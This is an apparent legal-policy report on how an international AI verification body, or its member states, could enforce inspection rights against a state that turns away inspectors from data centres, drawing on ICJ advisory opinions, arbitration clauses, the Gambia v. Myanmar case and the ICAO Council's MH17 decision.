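| An international organisation | Covered by neither set | 2011 articles |

Under the 1949 opinion, an organisation such as the UN can still bring a claim when a state breaches a duty owed to it. Article 33 of the 2001 articles also preserves any rights that a state's wrongdoing may give to "any person or entity other than a State". But there is no agreed set of detailed rules on when an organisation counts as injured and what it can demand.

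Lawyers usually fill the gap by reading "organisation" where the 2001 articles have "state". The 2011 articles make this look reasonable, because they adapted the 2001 tests in much the same way for claims against organisations. But this is still an argument by analogy, and it works better for some tests than for others.

The analogy is easy under a nuclear-style agreement, because State A owed the duty to the body individually, so the body is injured. Under a chemical-style treaty, the body would have to argue that State A owed access to a group made up of the other members and the body, and that the refusal specially affected the body because State A turned away the body's inspectors. A tribunal could accept that, but State A would point out that article 42 refers to a group of states. The argument about radical change is of little use to the body, because it has no AI programme of its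 own to restrain.

A more ambitious argument, by analogy with article 48, is that the body could claim as guardian of the treaty without showing that State A owed it the duty. Article 49 of the 2011 set offers some support, because it lets an uninjured organisation complain of another organisation's breach if the duty is owed to the international community as a whole and protecting the underlying interest is among the claimant's functions. The body's verification role would satisfy the second condition. The first would be much harder to meet, since a promise among thirty states about data centres is not obviously owed to the whole world.

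### What could the body ask for?

Under the 2001 articles, a state that is breaching an obligation must stop, whether or not the breach caused financial loss. If those rules apply to organisations by analogy, the body can ask for access without proving such a loss, because State A still owes it that access.

Whether State A still owes access depends on how the treaty describes the right. If inspectors may visit at any reasonable time, the breach continues each day State A refuses them, and the remedy is to let them in. If the treaty instead allows two visits a year, State A might refuse one in June, admit inspectors in December, and then say that the June breach is over and that the body is entitled only to next year's visits. The body should then ask for an extra visit to replace the one it lost.

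The replacement may be worth less than the original. The 2001 articles call for restitution, which means restoring the position before the breach, unless that is impossible or the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit. Nobody can recreate the condition of a data centre on a particular morning in June, but a tribunal could order the nearest substitute, such as handing over that month's power records and job logs or re-running some of the declared computing jobs. These orders would be useful only if the records survived, so the body's first letter of protest should demand that State A preserve them.

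Compensation covers losses that the claimant can express in money. These would include the wasted trip and any satellite images or extra analysts the body paid for to find out what it could have learned at the site. The body would have to show that the refusal caused those costs. State A might rely on a clause like the one in the IAEA terms under which the agency and a member state each bear their own expenses. The body would answer that the clause divides the cost of carrying out the agreement, and that these costs arose because State A did not carry it out.

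A declaration that State A broke its duty would be a form of satisfaction, which can also include an acknowledgement of the breach or a formal apology. For a verification body, the declaration could be more valuable than the money. State A will often claim that its refusal was lawful because the site was exempt or the inspectors' papers were out of order. A ruling that rejects this excuse would make it harder to use again, and other members could rely on the ruling when deciding how to respond.

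The body could also ask for guarantees of non-repetition, which the 2001 articles provide for where the circumstances require them. These can include practical measures as well as promises. State A could agree to issue visas in advance, name an official with authority to open the site at any hour, or let the body install cameras that keep recording between visits. A tribunal might hesitate to order cameras that the treaty does not mention, so the body would be more likely to get them in a settlement.

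If State A's breach was failing to make Developer D supply the right model, the body would need that model, the true training records and a new test at State A's expense. Access to a site would not remedy this breach. The body would also have to withdraw its report that the model was safe, and it could ask State A to acknowledge publicly that the evaluators had received false information.

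## Which courts or tribunals could hear the body's claim against a state?

Article 34 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice allows only states to be parties to cases. An AI verification body therefore could not sue State A there for refusing an inspection, even if State A consented. Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, would have to ratify an amendment to change this rule, so drafters of an AI treaty should assume that it will not change.

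Article 34 does give organisations a smaller role in cases between states. The judges can ask an organisation for relevant information, and they must accept any that it offers on its own initiative. An AI body could send them its inspection reports. But it would not control the claim, and if no state sued State A, there would be no case in which to use the reports.

To start proceedings itself, the body would have to seek an advisory opinion, go to arbitration or find a court that accepts organisations.

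### Advisory opinions

Advisory proceedings have no parties, so the bar in Article 34 does not apply. Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly and the Security Council may ask the Court about any legal question. Other UN organs and the specialised agencies need the Assembly's authorisation and may ask only about legal questions that arise within the scope of their activities. The WHO's question about nuclear weapons fell outside that scope.

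An agency's request for an advisory opinion succeeded in May 2026. Members of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, disagreed about whether a 1948 convention on freedom of association protects the right to strike. They spent 11 years trying to settle the matter internally, according to Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law*. The ILO's Governing Body then voted to ask the Court, over the objections of the employers' group and several governments. It relied on the ILO's constitution and a clause in the ILO's agreement with the UN, according to ELW Network's *ICJ Advisory Opinion* (2026).

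In *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the International Court of Justice accepted that the ILO was authorised to request an opinion, that its Governing Body could make the request, and that the question was a legal one within the ILO's activities. UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026) reports that the judges found, by 10 votes to 4, that the convention protects the right to strike. The judges did not define the right's content, scope or conditions, and the Governing Body was due to consider the opinion in November, according to Third World Network.

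The objectors could not veto the ILO's request, which is encouraging for an AI body whose council includes the accused state. But the Court's answer came two and a half years after the vote. An AI body might wait as long and learn only that members must admit inspectors to declared data centres, not whether State A's security exemption covers a particular building. The Court can move much faster, though, and in 1988 it answered an urgent question from the General Assembly in less than two months.

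Existing inspectorates do not all have the same right to request advisory opinions from the International Court of Justice. The IAEA is not a specialised agency, but the General Assembly authorised it in 1957 to request opinions on legal questions within the scope of its activities. Its board and its general conference can each send a question directly, although neither has ever done so. The OPCW has a weaker right, because the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its conference and its council request an opinion only "subject to authorization from the General Assembly". It has no general authorisation like the IAEA's, so it would need the Assembly's approval before sending a question.

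An AI body would do best to get a general authorisation at the start, as the IAEA did, before any particular state is under suspicion. The treaty alone cannot provide this, because only the Assembly can grant it. An organisation with no formal link to the UN, as the World AI Cooperation Organization might be, would have to persuade friendly governments to propose an Assembly resolution asking its question.

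State A could not block an opinion just by withholding its consent. The Court established this in 1950, when Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania objected to a request about their peace treaties. But the judges may decline to answer, and State A would argue that the body was using the advisory procedure to avoid the rule that states need not litigate without their consent. In its 1975 opinion on Western Sahara, the Court accepted that this could be a compelling reason to refuse. It has never refused a request on that ground, and in 1980 it answered the WHO's question during the organization's dispute with Egypt.

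Disputed facts could cause more trouble. In 1923 the Court's predecessor declined to answer a question about Eastern Carelia, a region in dispute between Finland and Russia, partly because Russia would not take part and the judges could not establish the facts without it. State A could cause the same problem by refusing to explain what its chips were doing. The body should therefore ask only whether a member breaches the treaty by keeping inspectors out of a declared site, not what the chips there were doing.

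### Opinions that the parties must accept

States can agree in advance to treat an advisory opinion as binding. Section 30 of the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the UN does this for disputes about the convention between the UN and a member. Unless the two sides choose another method, "a request shall be made" for an opinion on any legal question involved, and both must accept the answer as "decisive". The opinion binds the state because the state promised in the convention to accept it, so the Court's Statute did not have to change.

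The UN first used section 30 in its dispute with Malaysia over the human rights expert Param Cumaraswamy. In 1995 he had told a magazine about complaints that business interests had manipulated Malaysian courts, and companies and lawyers sued him for defamation, seeking more than $100 million in total. The Secretary-General found that he had spoken in his official capacity and was therefore immune, but the Malaysian courts let the lawsuits continue.

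The Economic and Social Council asked for an opinion in August 1998, and the Court gave it in April 1999. The judges found by 14 votes to 1 that Cumaraswamy was immune, and by 13 votes to 2 that Malaysia should have told its courts about the Secretary-General's finding. They added that a national court should presume such a finding to be correct and may set it aside only for the most compelling reasons. In 2000 the High Court in Kuala Lumpur upheld his immunity in one of the suits.

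An AI body could well face a similar dispute if, for example, its evaluators reported that Developer D had supplied false training records and D sued them for defamation in State A. With a clause like section 30 and a UN organ willing to make the request, the body could get a ruling that State A had promised to accept. The IAEA's agreement on its privileges and immunities contains such a clause, which the agency could use if a member that had joined the agreement arrested an inspector.

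Section 30 covers only disputes about the 1946 convention, which deals with immunities, premises and staff. State A probably would not violate anyone's immunity only by refusing to admit inspectors. To cover refusals, drafters would have to put a clause like Section 30 in the main AI treaty and extend it to all of a member's duties to the body, including access.

States can also opt out by making a reservation when they join a treaty. China joined the 1946 convention with a reservation to section 30, as Romania had done. In 1989, the UN asked the Court about the immunity of Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian expert, and Romania argued that its reservation prevented the Court from answering. The Court answered anyway, because the request relied on the ordinary advisory procedure. If State A made a similar reservation to an AI body's treaty, the Court might still be able to give an opinion, but State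 A would have no duty to accept it. The treaty can prohibit such reservations, but some governments might then refuse to join.

### The UN's warnings to Israel

The UN spent much of 2026 threatening to use section 30 of the 1946 convention again. The 2025 opinion on Israel's duties to the UN had not settled the matter, because the General Assembly requested it through the ordinary procedure. The UN General Assembly's *Request for an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2024) mentioned the convention, but the Assembly made the request under Article 96 of the Charter and Article 65 of the Court's Statute, according to a note by the Secretary-General (United Nations, 2025). Before a vote on the opinion in December 2025, the US mission to the UN stressed that such opinions "are not binding", as quoted in JNS's *Israel says no to UN resolution demanding it work with UNRWA*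 (2025).

On 8 January 2026, Guterres wrote to the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, about the treatment of UNRWA. According to Arab News' *UN could take Israel to top court* (2026), he complained that Israeli authorities had entered the agency's East Jerusalem compound without consent and taken computers, furniture and medical storage units. He warned that he might refer the dispute to the Court under the 1946 convention unless Israel repealed its laws against UNRWA and returned the property. Israel's UN ambassador, Danny Danon, said his government was "not fazed" (Nichols, *UN chief warns he could refer Israel to world court*, 2026).

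Later that month, bulldozers destroyed most of the compound's structures. Guterres sent a second warning about three weeks afterwards, according to Ynet's *UN chief threatens legal action against Israel over demolition of UNRWA compound*. He sent a third around the start of September, after Israeli forces entered an UNRWA training centre for the fifth time since May, by his count. Rosenberg (2026), in *UN threatens to sue Israel over seizure of UNRWA facility in Jerusalem*, quotes him citing section 30 and reserving the UN's right to claim for damage. But the wording was still conditional: "a situation may arise in which a dispute has crystallized". Guterres had not announced any step towards the Court, according to Sada El-Balad's *جوتيريس يهدد "إسرائيل" باللجوء لمحكمة العدل الدولية*. By late November, the Court's list of cases showed no request.

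A Secretary-General cannot request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, so the headlines about suing Israel overstated his power. The General Assembly or another authorised organ would have to vote to request one. The Assembly would probably do so, since in December 2025 it welcomed the Court's earlier opinion by 139 votes to 12, with 19 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Welcoming International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion*). The UN may have delayed because it preferred to negotiate, or because it would have fewer threats left to make if Israel ignored a binding opinion.

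The accused state also depends on UN organs. AURDIP's *ICJ Advisory Opinion Key Conclusions Relating to UNRWA* (2025) notes that the judges told Israel in 2025 to raise any concerns about abuse of immunity through section 30. But states cannot request advisory opinions, so Israel would have needed a UN organ to request one on its behalf. An AI treaty would be fairer, and probably more acceptable to governments, if it required the body to forward a question whenever either side wanted an answer.

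This timing is worrying for an inspectorate, because almost eight months separated the first letter from the third, and State A could empty a data centre in far less time. An AI treaty could provide that a dispute exists if State A has not admitted the inspectors within, for example, 14 days of a written protest. The body could then act on the dispute.

### Arbitration

Arbitrators get their power from an agreement between the two sides, so they can hear an organisation's claim and make a binding award. A state that has accepted arbitration may still refuse to take part, as the United States did in 1988.

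The UN's 1947 headquarters agreement with the United States refers unresolved disputes to three arbitrators. In December 1987, the United States passed a law prohibiting offices of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which had an observer mission at the UN in New York. The Secretary-General invoked the arbitration clause and named his arbitrator. American officials first replied that there was no dispute yet, because they had not enforced the law. In March 1988 they decided to close the mission and said that arbitration would serve no useful purpose.

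The General Assembly asked the Court whether the United States had to arbitrate, and the judges unanimously found that it did. They held that a dispute existed because the two sides took opposing positions on the agreement, even though the United States had not tried to justify its actions under it. They also held that a state cannot use its own legislation to escape an international obligation. The arbitration never took place because a federal judge in New York ruled in June that the 1987 law did not apply to the mission, and the government did not appeal.

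The UN therefore needed an advisory opinion just to establish that the United States had to go to arbitration. An AI body without access to the Court could not have requested one. The appointment rules also had a gap. The President of the Court could choose the third arbitrator if the first two failed to agree, but the clause did not provide for a side that refused to name its own. The Court had considered a similar gap in 1950, in its second opinion on the peace treaties. Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania had refused to appoint members to the commissions meant to hear disputes. The Court held that the UN Secretary-General could not appoint the third member while one side had not appointed its own, so the commissions could not be formed.

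The IAEA's standard safeguards terms close this gap by letting the President of the Court appoint the missing arbitrator, so State A could not stop the proceedings by staying away. Under paragraph 22, each side has 30 days from the request for arbitration to name an arbitrator. Those two then have 30 days to choose a chair. If they don't, either side can ask the President to choose one. Two arbitrators are enough to decide the case, and their rulings on their own jurisdiction bind both sides.

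It could still slow them down. Suppose an AI body uses these terms and requests arbitration on 1 June. State A does nothing, so the body turns to the President on 1 July. If he takes two weeks to appoint State A's arbitrator, the two arbitrators have until mid-August to agree on a chair. If they fail and he takes another two weeks to appoint one, the full tribunal is in place at the end of August, three months after the request, and has yet to consider any evidence.

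Paragraph 22's exception for the IAEA board's findings, and for any action the board takes on them, prevents a state from delaying an urgent security decision through litigation. But if an AI treaty copied the exception unchanged, it could block the body's own claim. Once the council had issued a finding based on the refused inspection, State A might argue that any claim over the refusal was now a dispute about the finding, and so outside the arbitrators' power. The treaty should exclude only a state's challenge to the finding and leave the body free to bring a claim for access.

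The IAEA is not publicly known to have taken any state to arbitration over safeguards, so nobody knows how arbitrators would handle a refused inspection. Arbitrators have decided other disputes between organisations and states. In 1990 a tribunal ruled on tax privileges that the European Molecular Biology Laboratory claimed from Germany. In 2003 another ruled that France could tax the pensions of retired staff of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. Both cases concerned the meaning of a headquarters agreement, and the relevant facts would not disappear while the arbitrators deliberated.

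Drafters could adopt existing arbitration rules instead of writing their own. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which helps parties run arbitrations but has no permanent bench of judges, issued rules for disputes between organisations and states in 1996, and its 2012 rules also cover such disputes. The 2012 rules provide for appointing arbitrators when one side will not cooperate, and they allow arbitrators to order temporary measures before the final award, such as preserving evidence. They apply only if both sides have agreed to use them, but one sentence in the AI treaty could record that agreement for every member.

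Temporary measures would be especially useful to a verification body. While they considered the claim, arbitrators could order State A to keep its power records and job logs, or to leave the chips where they are. Since nobody can make such an order before the tribunal exists, an AI treaty could name a standing arbitrator who could act within a few days. Governments may be wary of giving one person that power over a sensitive site. They might accept it if the arbitrator could only order a state to preserve evidence, not to open the building.

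### Getting into another court through a small treaty

Small island states have shown that a new organisation can get access to an existing court without asking the General Assembly. On 31 October 2021, Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu signed a treaty creating the Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law. The treaty came into force the same day and authorised the commission to request advisory opinions from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a court in Hamburg set up under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

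The tribunal's rules allow it to give an advisory opinion if an international agreement related to the convention's purposes specifically provides for the request. In December 2022 the commission asked what the convention required states to do about the effects of climate change on the oceans. China, among others, argued that the full tribunal had no power to give advisory opinions. In May 2024 the judges unanimously held that it did. They found that greenhouse gas emissions from human activity count as marine pollution and that states must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control it.

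A treaty between two very small states thus led to an authoritative reading of duties that bind more than 160 states. This approach may appeal to governments that want AI rules but cannot get the largest AI powers to join a new body. But the opinion concerned obligations that the large emitters had already accepted. A small AI treaty could not create duties for countries outside it, and no existing AI convention has its own court or a membership as broad as that of the law of the sea convention.

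The Hamburg tribunal is also an unlikely place for an AI case. A question about a data centre on a moored barge, or about damage to undersea cables, might be connected enough with the sea to qualify for an opinion, but one about a warehouse full of chips far inland would not. The tribunal's statute also allows bodies other than states to bring cases under another agreement that gives it jurisdiction, if all the parties to the case accept. The text does not limit such agreements to maritime matters. An AI treaty could try to use this provision, but the judges might well conclude that their tribunal was not meant for disputes about computing. Organisations and companies can use the tribunal's special chamber for seabed mining because the law of the sea convention expressly allows it.

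The small island model is useful at courts whose rules let other treaties extend their jurisdiction. It would not work at the International Court of Justice, because the UN Charter determines who may request an opinion and the Court's Statute determines who may sue. If no other court is suitable, members of an AI treaty could create their own tribunal. A permanent court would be expensive for a body that might bring one case in ten years, so a list of arbitrators available at short notice would probably make more sense.

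### Are courts unneeded, or just hard to reach?

Organisations and states rarely litigate against each other. This could mean that negotiation would be enough for an AI body, or that organisations would sue more often if they could. The International Law Commission's work on these disputes provides some evidence for both interpretations.

*Second report on the settlement of disputes* (Reinisch, 2024) draws on replies to a questionnaire sent to states and organisations in December 2022. According to the replies, disputes between two organisations were very rare. Disputes between organisations and states were more frequent, and often concerned headquarters, privileges and immunities. The UN reported that these made up most of its disputes under public international law. Some organisations reported that they had never had a dispute with a state.

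This is weak evidence about inspections. Disagreements about an office or a tax exemption usually arise between an organisation and a government that expect to keep working together, and a delay in settling them often does little harm. But a state that is hiding a training run may want to prolong the talks. The questionnaire could also miss conflicts over verification, because an inspectorate that reports a state to its governing board may see this as a compliance matter rather than a legal dispute.

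The Commission's drafting committee debated why organisations use courts so little. Reinisch had proposed a guideline stating that organisations use arbitration and court proceedings less because treaties often fail to provide for them. The committee removed that statement. Some members doubted the premise and gave examples of organisations that did have access, while others doubted that more access would lead to more cases. According to a statement by Phoebe Okowa (2024), who chaired the committee that year, the prevailing view was that the lack of litigation "seemed to be a policy choice".

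The resulting text is cautious. Part Two of the draft guidelines covers disputes between organisations, and between organisations and states. It recommends that the parties settle disputes in good faith, by suitable means, and that arbitration and court proceedings become "more widely accessible". Reinisch had wanted them to be "more widely used". Part Two also requires arbitrators and judges to be independent and impartial and to follow due process. On 29 May 2026, Fife presented all 12 draft guidelines and recommended that the Commission adopt them on first reading.

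None of the 12 is a model dispute clause that an AI treaty could copy, although Germany, Chile and a good number of other states had shown interest in such clauses. Viet Nam had suggested leaving disputes over members' annual contributions out of the project.

The European Union shows that an organisation with the power to sue its members may use it often. Its treaties let the European Commission, the EU's executive, take member states to the Court of Justice of the European Union for breaking EU law, and the court can fine a state that ignores a judgment. The Commission brings dozens of such cases in a typical year. Most disputes end before a judgment, but the governments negotiate knowing that the Commission can go to court without their permission. However, EU members have accepted a degree of common authority that few states would grant an AI body.

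Policy choice and lack of access can both explain why an organisation brings no claim against a state. In the dispute with Israel, the UN had a procedure and probably the votes, but by late November 2026 it had not used them. An AI body with no dispute clause would not have that choice. An organisation and a state can in principle always agree to arbitrate, as some members of the drafting committee pointed out, but State A is much more likely to agree when it joins the treaty and expects other countries to be the ones accused than after it has turned inspectors away.

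## Could member states sue instead, or could the body decide the case itself?

The International Court of Justice is open to states, so another member of the AI treaty, State B, could try to sue State A there over the refused inspection. But State A turned away the body's inspectors and did State B no obvious harm. State B would therefore have to show that State A owed every party to the treaty a duty to admit the inspectors, so that any party may complain. Lawyers call such a duty an obligation *erga omnes partes* ("towards all the parties").

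### How the law changed after 1966

The Court once took a much narrower view. In 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League of Nations, sued South Africa over its treatment of the people of South West Africa, now Namibia, which it governed under a League mandate. In 1966 the judges split 7 to 7, and the President's casting vote defeated the claim. The majority held that a League member could enforce the few clauses that protected its own interests, such as those on missionaries, but that South Africa was accountable for its treatment of the population only to the League, which had dissolved in 1946.

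State A could still use that reasoning if an AI treaty gives all supervision to the verification body. It could argue that it owes access only to the body, which cannot sue at the Court. Drafters who want to strengthen the body's own claim should therefore make clear that members owe each other the same duty.

The Court began to change its position in 1970, when it remarked that states owe some duties, including the duty not to commit genocide, to the international community as a whole. In 2012 it applied a similar idea to the Convention against Torture, in a case where Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of torture. The judges held that all parties to the convention share an interest in compliance, so they did not need to decide whether Belgium had a special interest. A special court in Dakar convicted Habré in 2016.

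The Gambia then took the rule further by accusing Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The Gambia is in West Africa and had no direct connection to the violence. Myanmar objected that only an injured state could sue. In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2022), the International Court of Justice rejected the objection by 15 votes to 1. The judges reasoned that if the law required a special interest, no state could bring a claim in many situations. The victims did not have to be Gambian, and it did not matter that Bangladesh, which had taken in many of the refugees, was more directly affected.

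On 19 November 2026 the judges found, by 9 votes to 6, that Myanmar had committed genocide. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026), they also held that The Gambia could seek reparations on behalf of the Rohingya. By analogy, State B could ask the Court to order State A to admit the body's inspectors, even though the body would not be a party to the case.

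The case took seven years.

| Step | Date | Time since filing |
|---|---|---|
| The Gambia files its case | 11 November 2019 | |
| Court orders provisional measures | 23 January 2020 | 10 weeks |
| Myanmar raises its objections | 20 January 2021 | 1 year 2 months |
| Hearings on the objections | 21–28 February 2022 | 2 years 3 months |
| Court rejects the objections | 22 July 2022 | 2 years 8 months |
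| Hearings on the merits | 12–29 January 2026 | 6 years 2 months |
| Final judgment | 19 November 2026 | 7 years |

The objections alone stopped work on the merits for 18 months. The provisional measures, binding orders that apply until the final judgment, came much sooner. They required Myanmar to preserve evidence and to report on its compliance, first within four months and then every six months. But according to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026), the Court found in its final judgment that Myanmar had not preserved the evidence as ordered. State B could ask for a similar order covering State A's job logs and power records. Even a ten-week wait for the order might be too long if the data centre's operators routinely overwrite their logs.

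### What State B would need

State A must have accepted the Court's jurisdiction, either through a dispute clause in the treaty or through a general declaration. The Gambia relied on Article IX of the Genocide Convention, which lets either side take a dispute to the Court. Neither The Gambia nor Myanmar had opted out of that article, whereas Bangladesh had made a reservation to it. Arms control treaties usually provide less access to the Court. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no dispute clause, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a referral to the Court only by mutual consent.

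In 2014, the Marshall Islands tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to pursue disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in general terms, so the other six cases did not go ahead. In 2016, the judges dismissed the remaining three because they found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed.

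State B could avoid that last problem by writing to State A before it sues. On 11 October 2019, a month before it sued, The Gambia sent Myanmar a diplomatic note setting out its legal position. Myanmar did not answer, and the Court treated that silence as one sign that Myanmar rejected the claims. State B's letter should identify the data centre and the treaty article, and allow a reasonable time for a reply.

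The verification body could encourage State B to sue, and perhaps help with the costs. When The Gambia sued Myanmar, Myanmar argued that The Gambia was merely a proxy for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an intergovernmental body that backed the case. The judges unanimously disagreed, because The Gambia had sued in its own name over its own rights under the convention, and an organisation's support did not change that.

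However, the body could not force its members to sue. Members that buy chips or cloud computing from State A might prefer to stay out of the dispute, and a member that was itself hiding something would not want a precedent requiring access.

### Would AI safety duties qualify?

The treaty would also have to protect a common interest, and no court has decided whether AI safety is one. State B has a good argument that it is. Members would presumably accept inspections because an accident or deliberate misuse in one country could hurt people in many others. A refused inspection also rarely affects one state in particular, so if only specially injured states could sue, there could be no state able to enforce the duty, which is the result the judges wanted to avoid in 2022.

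The Convention against Torture and the Genocide Convention both protect people from atrocities, but states may also be able to sue without a special injury under other kinds of treaties. In 2014 the Court ruled against Japan in Australia's case over Antarctic whaling without asking whether Australia had suffered such an injury. This is only modest support because Japan had not challenged Australia's standing. In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, the Court treated the customary duty to prevent significant harm across borders as one that states owe to all. An AI treaty aimed at preventing accidents would partly resemble that duty.

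State A's lawyers would probably start with a 1951 passage, quoted by the Court in The Gambia's case, that describes parties to the Genocide Convention as having no "interests of their own" and no "perfect contractual balance" to maintain. Under a treaty that capped training runs, by contrast, each government would limit its own companies partly because its rivals did the same, and all of them would watch the balance closely. But this argument could backfire, since a breach that upsets that balance may make every other party an injured state, as with disarmament treaties.

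Judges have also objected to the rule itself. Xue Hanqin, the only judge to vote against The Gambia on standing, had already argued in her Habré dissent that a shared interest in compliance does not by itself entitle every party to sue. The Convention against Torture has its own monitoring committee and lets states opt out of the Court's jurisdiction, which in her view counted against a general right to litigate. Leonid Skotnikov agreed that Belgium could sue, but would have based its standing on the criminal proceedings it had opened against Habré.

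Xue's argument would be stronger under an AI treaty with its own inspectorate and council. State A could cite these bodies as evidence that the members had chosen supervision over lawsuits. State B would reply that the dispute clause must have some purpose. That reply should succeed if the clause covers any dispute about the treaty, but drafters could remove most of the doubt by stating that any party may bring a claim over a refused inspection without showing special injury.

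Even without such a sentence, a court would probably accept that members owe inspection and accident-prevention duties to each other. It would be less likely to accept this for a promise to supply chips to one particular member, because only that member benefits.

### What inspectors can add to the case

State B would probably have no evidence of its own about what happened inside the data centre, but the body's reports could supply it. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the Court found a UN fact-finding mission's reports generally reliable, even though the mission had used a lower standard of proof than the Court's. The mission's methods and its corroboration of accounts were central to that assessment. The judges gave no weight to others' legal conclusions, however. An AI inspector's report should therefore record who stopped the team,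 when and with what explanation, and need not add that State A "violated the treaty".

The Court also gave considerable weight to material from the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that collects evidence of crimes. According to IIMM's *The Gambia v. Myanmar Case at the ICJ* (2026), the IIMM gave both sides nine analytical reports, 40 witness statements and an affidavit from its head. An AI body would be wise to share its evidence with both sides too, because if it helped only State B, State A could portray the inspectors as part of State B's legal team.

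The judgment is especially helpful where a state has kept investigators out. According to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), the judges allowed themselves "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact" where Myanmar controlled the information, denied investigators access or failed to investigate properly. The Gambia still had to prove its case, but Myanmar could not fully benefit from gaps in the evidence it had helped to create.

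State B could ask for the same treatment if it accused State A of running a forbidden training job at the site it refused to open. State A would answer that it was protecting trade secrets or military work. The six judges who dissented on genocide similarly thought the majority had not excluded other reasonable explanations for Myanmar's conduct. State B would be safer making the refusal its main claim and the training job a secondary one, because the refusal is easier to prove and a court would be unlikely to demand the "fully conclusive" evidence it requires for genocide.

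The body can also send information directly to the judges under Article 34(2) of the Court's Statute. If a case raises a question about the meaning of an organisation's founding treaty, or of a convention adopted under it, Article 34(3) requires the Court's registrar to notify the organisation and send it the written arguments. In The Gambia's case, the registrar notified the UN and later asked whether it wanted to comment on Myanmar's objections. The UN declined in October 2021.

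An AI body should probably accept such an invitation, since it would know best how the inspection articles work in practice. But inspection files may contain a developer's trade secrets, and the Court normally sends each side whatever the other submits. The treaty should therefore settle in advance which records the body may hand over and who can remove sensitive details. These provisions of Article 34 cover only organisations of states, so a private evaluator would have to give its evidence to State A or State B.

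Other member states can intervene in a case without becoming parties. Eleven states intervened in the Myanmar case to argue about the meaning of the Genocide Convention. They could not submit facts about the case, but they stressed the value of UN fact-finding as evidence of intent, according to Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026). Friendly governments could likewise stress the value of an AI body's inspection reports as evidence.

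### When the organisation's council decides

States agreed to a different arrangement for civil aviation in the Chicago Convention of 1944, which set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN specialised agency with 193 members. Under Article 84, if members cannot settle a disagreement about the convention by negotiation, any state concerned can ask ICAO's Council, made up of 36 states elected by the full membership, to decide it. The losing side can appeal to the International Court of Justice or to an arbitral tribunal. States accept this procedure when they join, so a claimant does not need the other state's further consent.

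On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the ICAO Council, relying on Article 3 *bis*, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025) reports that Russia announced in June 2024 that it would stop taking part because it did not recognise ICAO's jurisdiction in the case. The Council continued without it and voted on 12 May 2025 that Russia had broken its obligations. ICAO announced that this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members.

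According to the Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025), Australia and the Netherlands wanted the Council to order Russia to negotiate over reparations. They also wanted the Council to oversee the talks and keep them to a timetable. The Council issued its reasoned decision on 30 June 2025. Russia appealed to the Court on 18 September and filed its full written argument in June 2026. The case was still pending in late 2026.

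Much of the appeal concerns Article 89 of the Chicago Convention, which preserves states' "freedom of action" in war. Russia contends that the convention does not apply to armed conflict and that the Council had no power to decide the case. The Council considered that operations that comply with the law of armed conflict do not violate Article 3 *bis*. In *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention?*, Pezzano (2026) argues that a state that starts a war of aggression cannot rely on the exception at all, but he doubts that this argument would be easy to apply to eastern Ukraine in 2014.

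An AI treaty will almost certainly have a national security exception, and State A would use it the way Russia has used Article 89. Drafters should give the council express power to decide whether the exception applies. Otherwise State A could claim that a data centre was military and then deny that the council could consider the claim.

The aviation model has another weakness that an AI treaty should not copy. Under Article 86 of the Chicago Convention, an appeal suspends most Council decisions until the appeal is decided. Under the same rule, State A could lose before the council, appeal, and keep the inspectors out for several more years. A better rule would keep an access order in force during the appeal unless the Court suspended it.

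### Can a council of governments be a fair judge?

Russia's foreign ministry complains that Council members represent their governments and are not independent judges, according to TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*. The complaint is self-interested but accurate. Governments instruct their representatives, who may vote with an ally or against an enemy. Russia had no seat when the Council decided the MH17 case. Members had voted it off in 2022 after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and it failed again at the next election, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Transport and Communications' *Russia blocked from ICAO Council*. Even with a seat, Russia could not have voted on its own case, because the convention bars parties to a dispute from voting on it.

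An earlier dispute gives more reason for concern. In 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and Qatar complained to the ICAO Council. The four states argued that the Council had no power to decide the case because the real dispute was about Qatar's alleged support for terrorism. The Council rejected their objections by secret ballot in June 2018, without deliberating or giving reasons, according to the case note *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* (2021).

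On appeal, the International Court of Justice upheld the Council's jurisdiction in July 2020. The judges held that the Council could consider matters outside aviation if necessary to decide an aviation dispute. They also found, without explaining why, that the Council's procedure had not fundamentally prejudiced "the requirements of a just procedure". They only hinted at dissatisfaction, observing that an appeal court can do its job better if the Council gives reasons. Almost three years after Qatar's complaint, nobody had yet decided whether the airspace closures were lawful.

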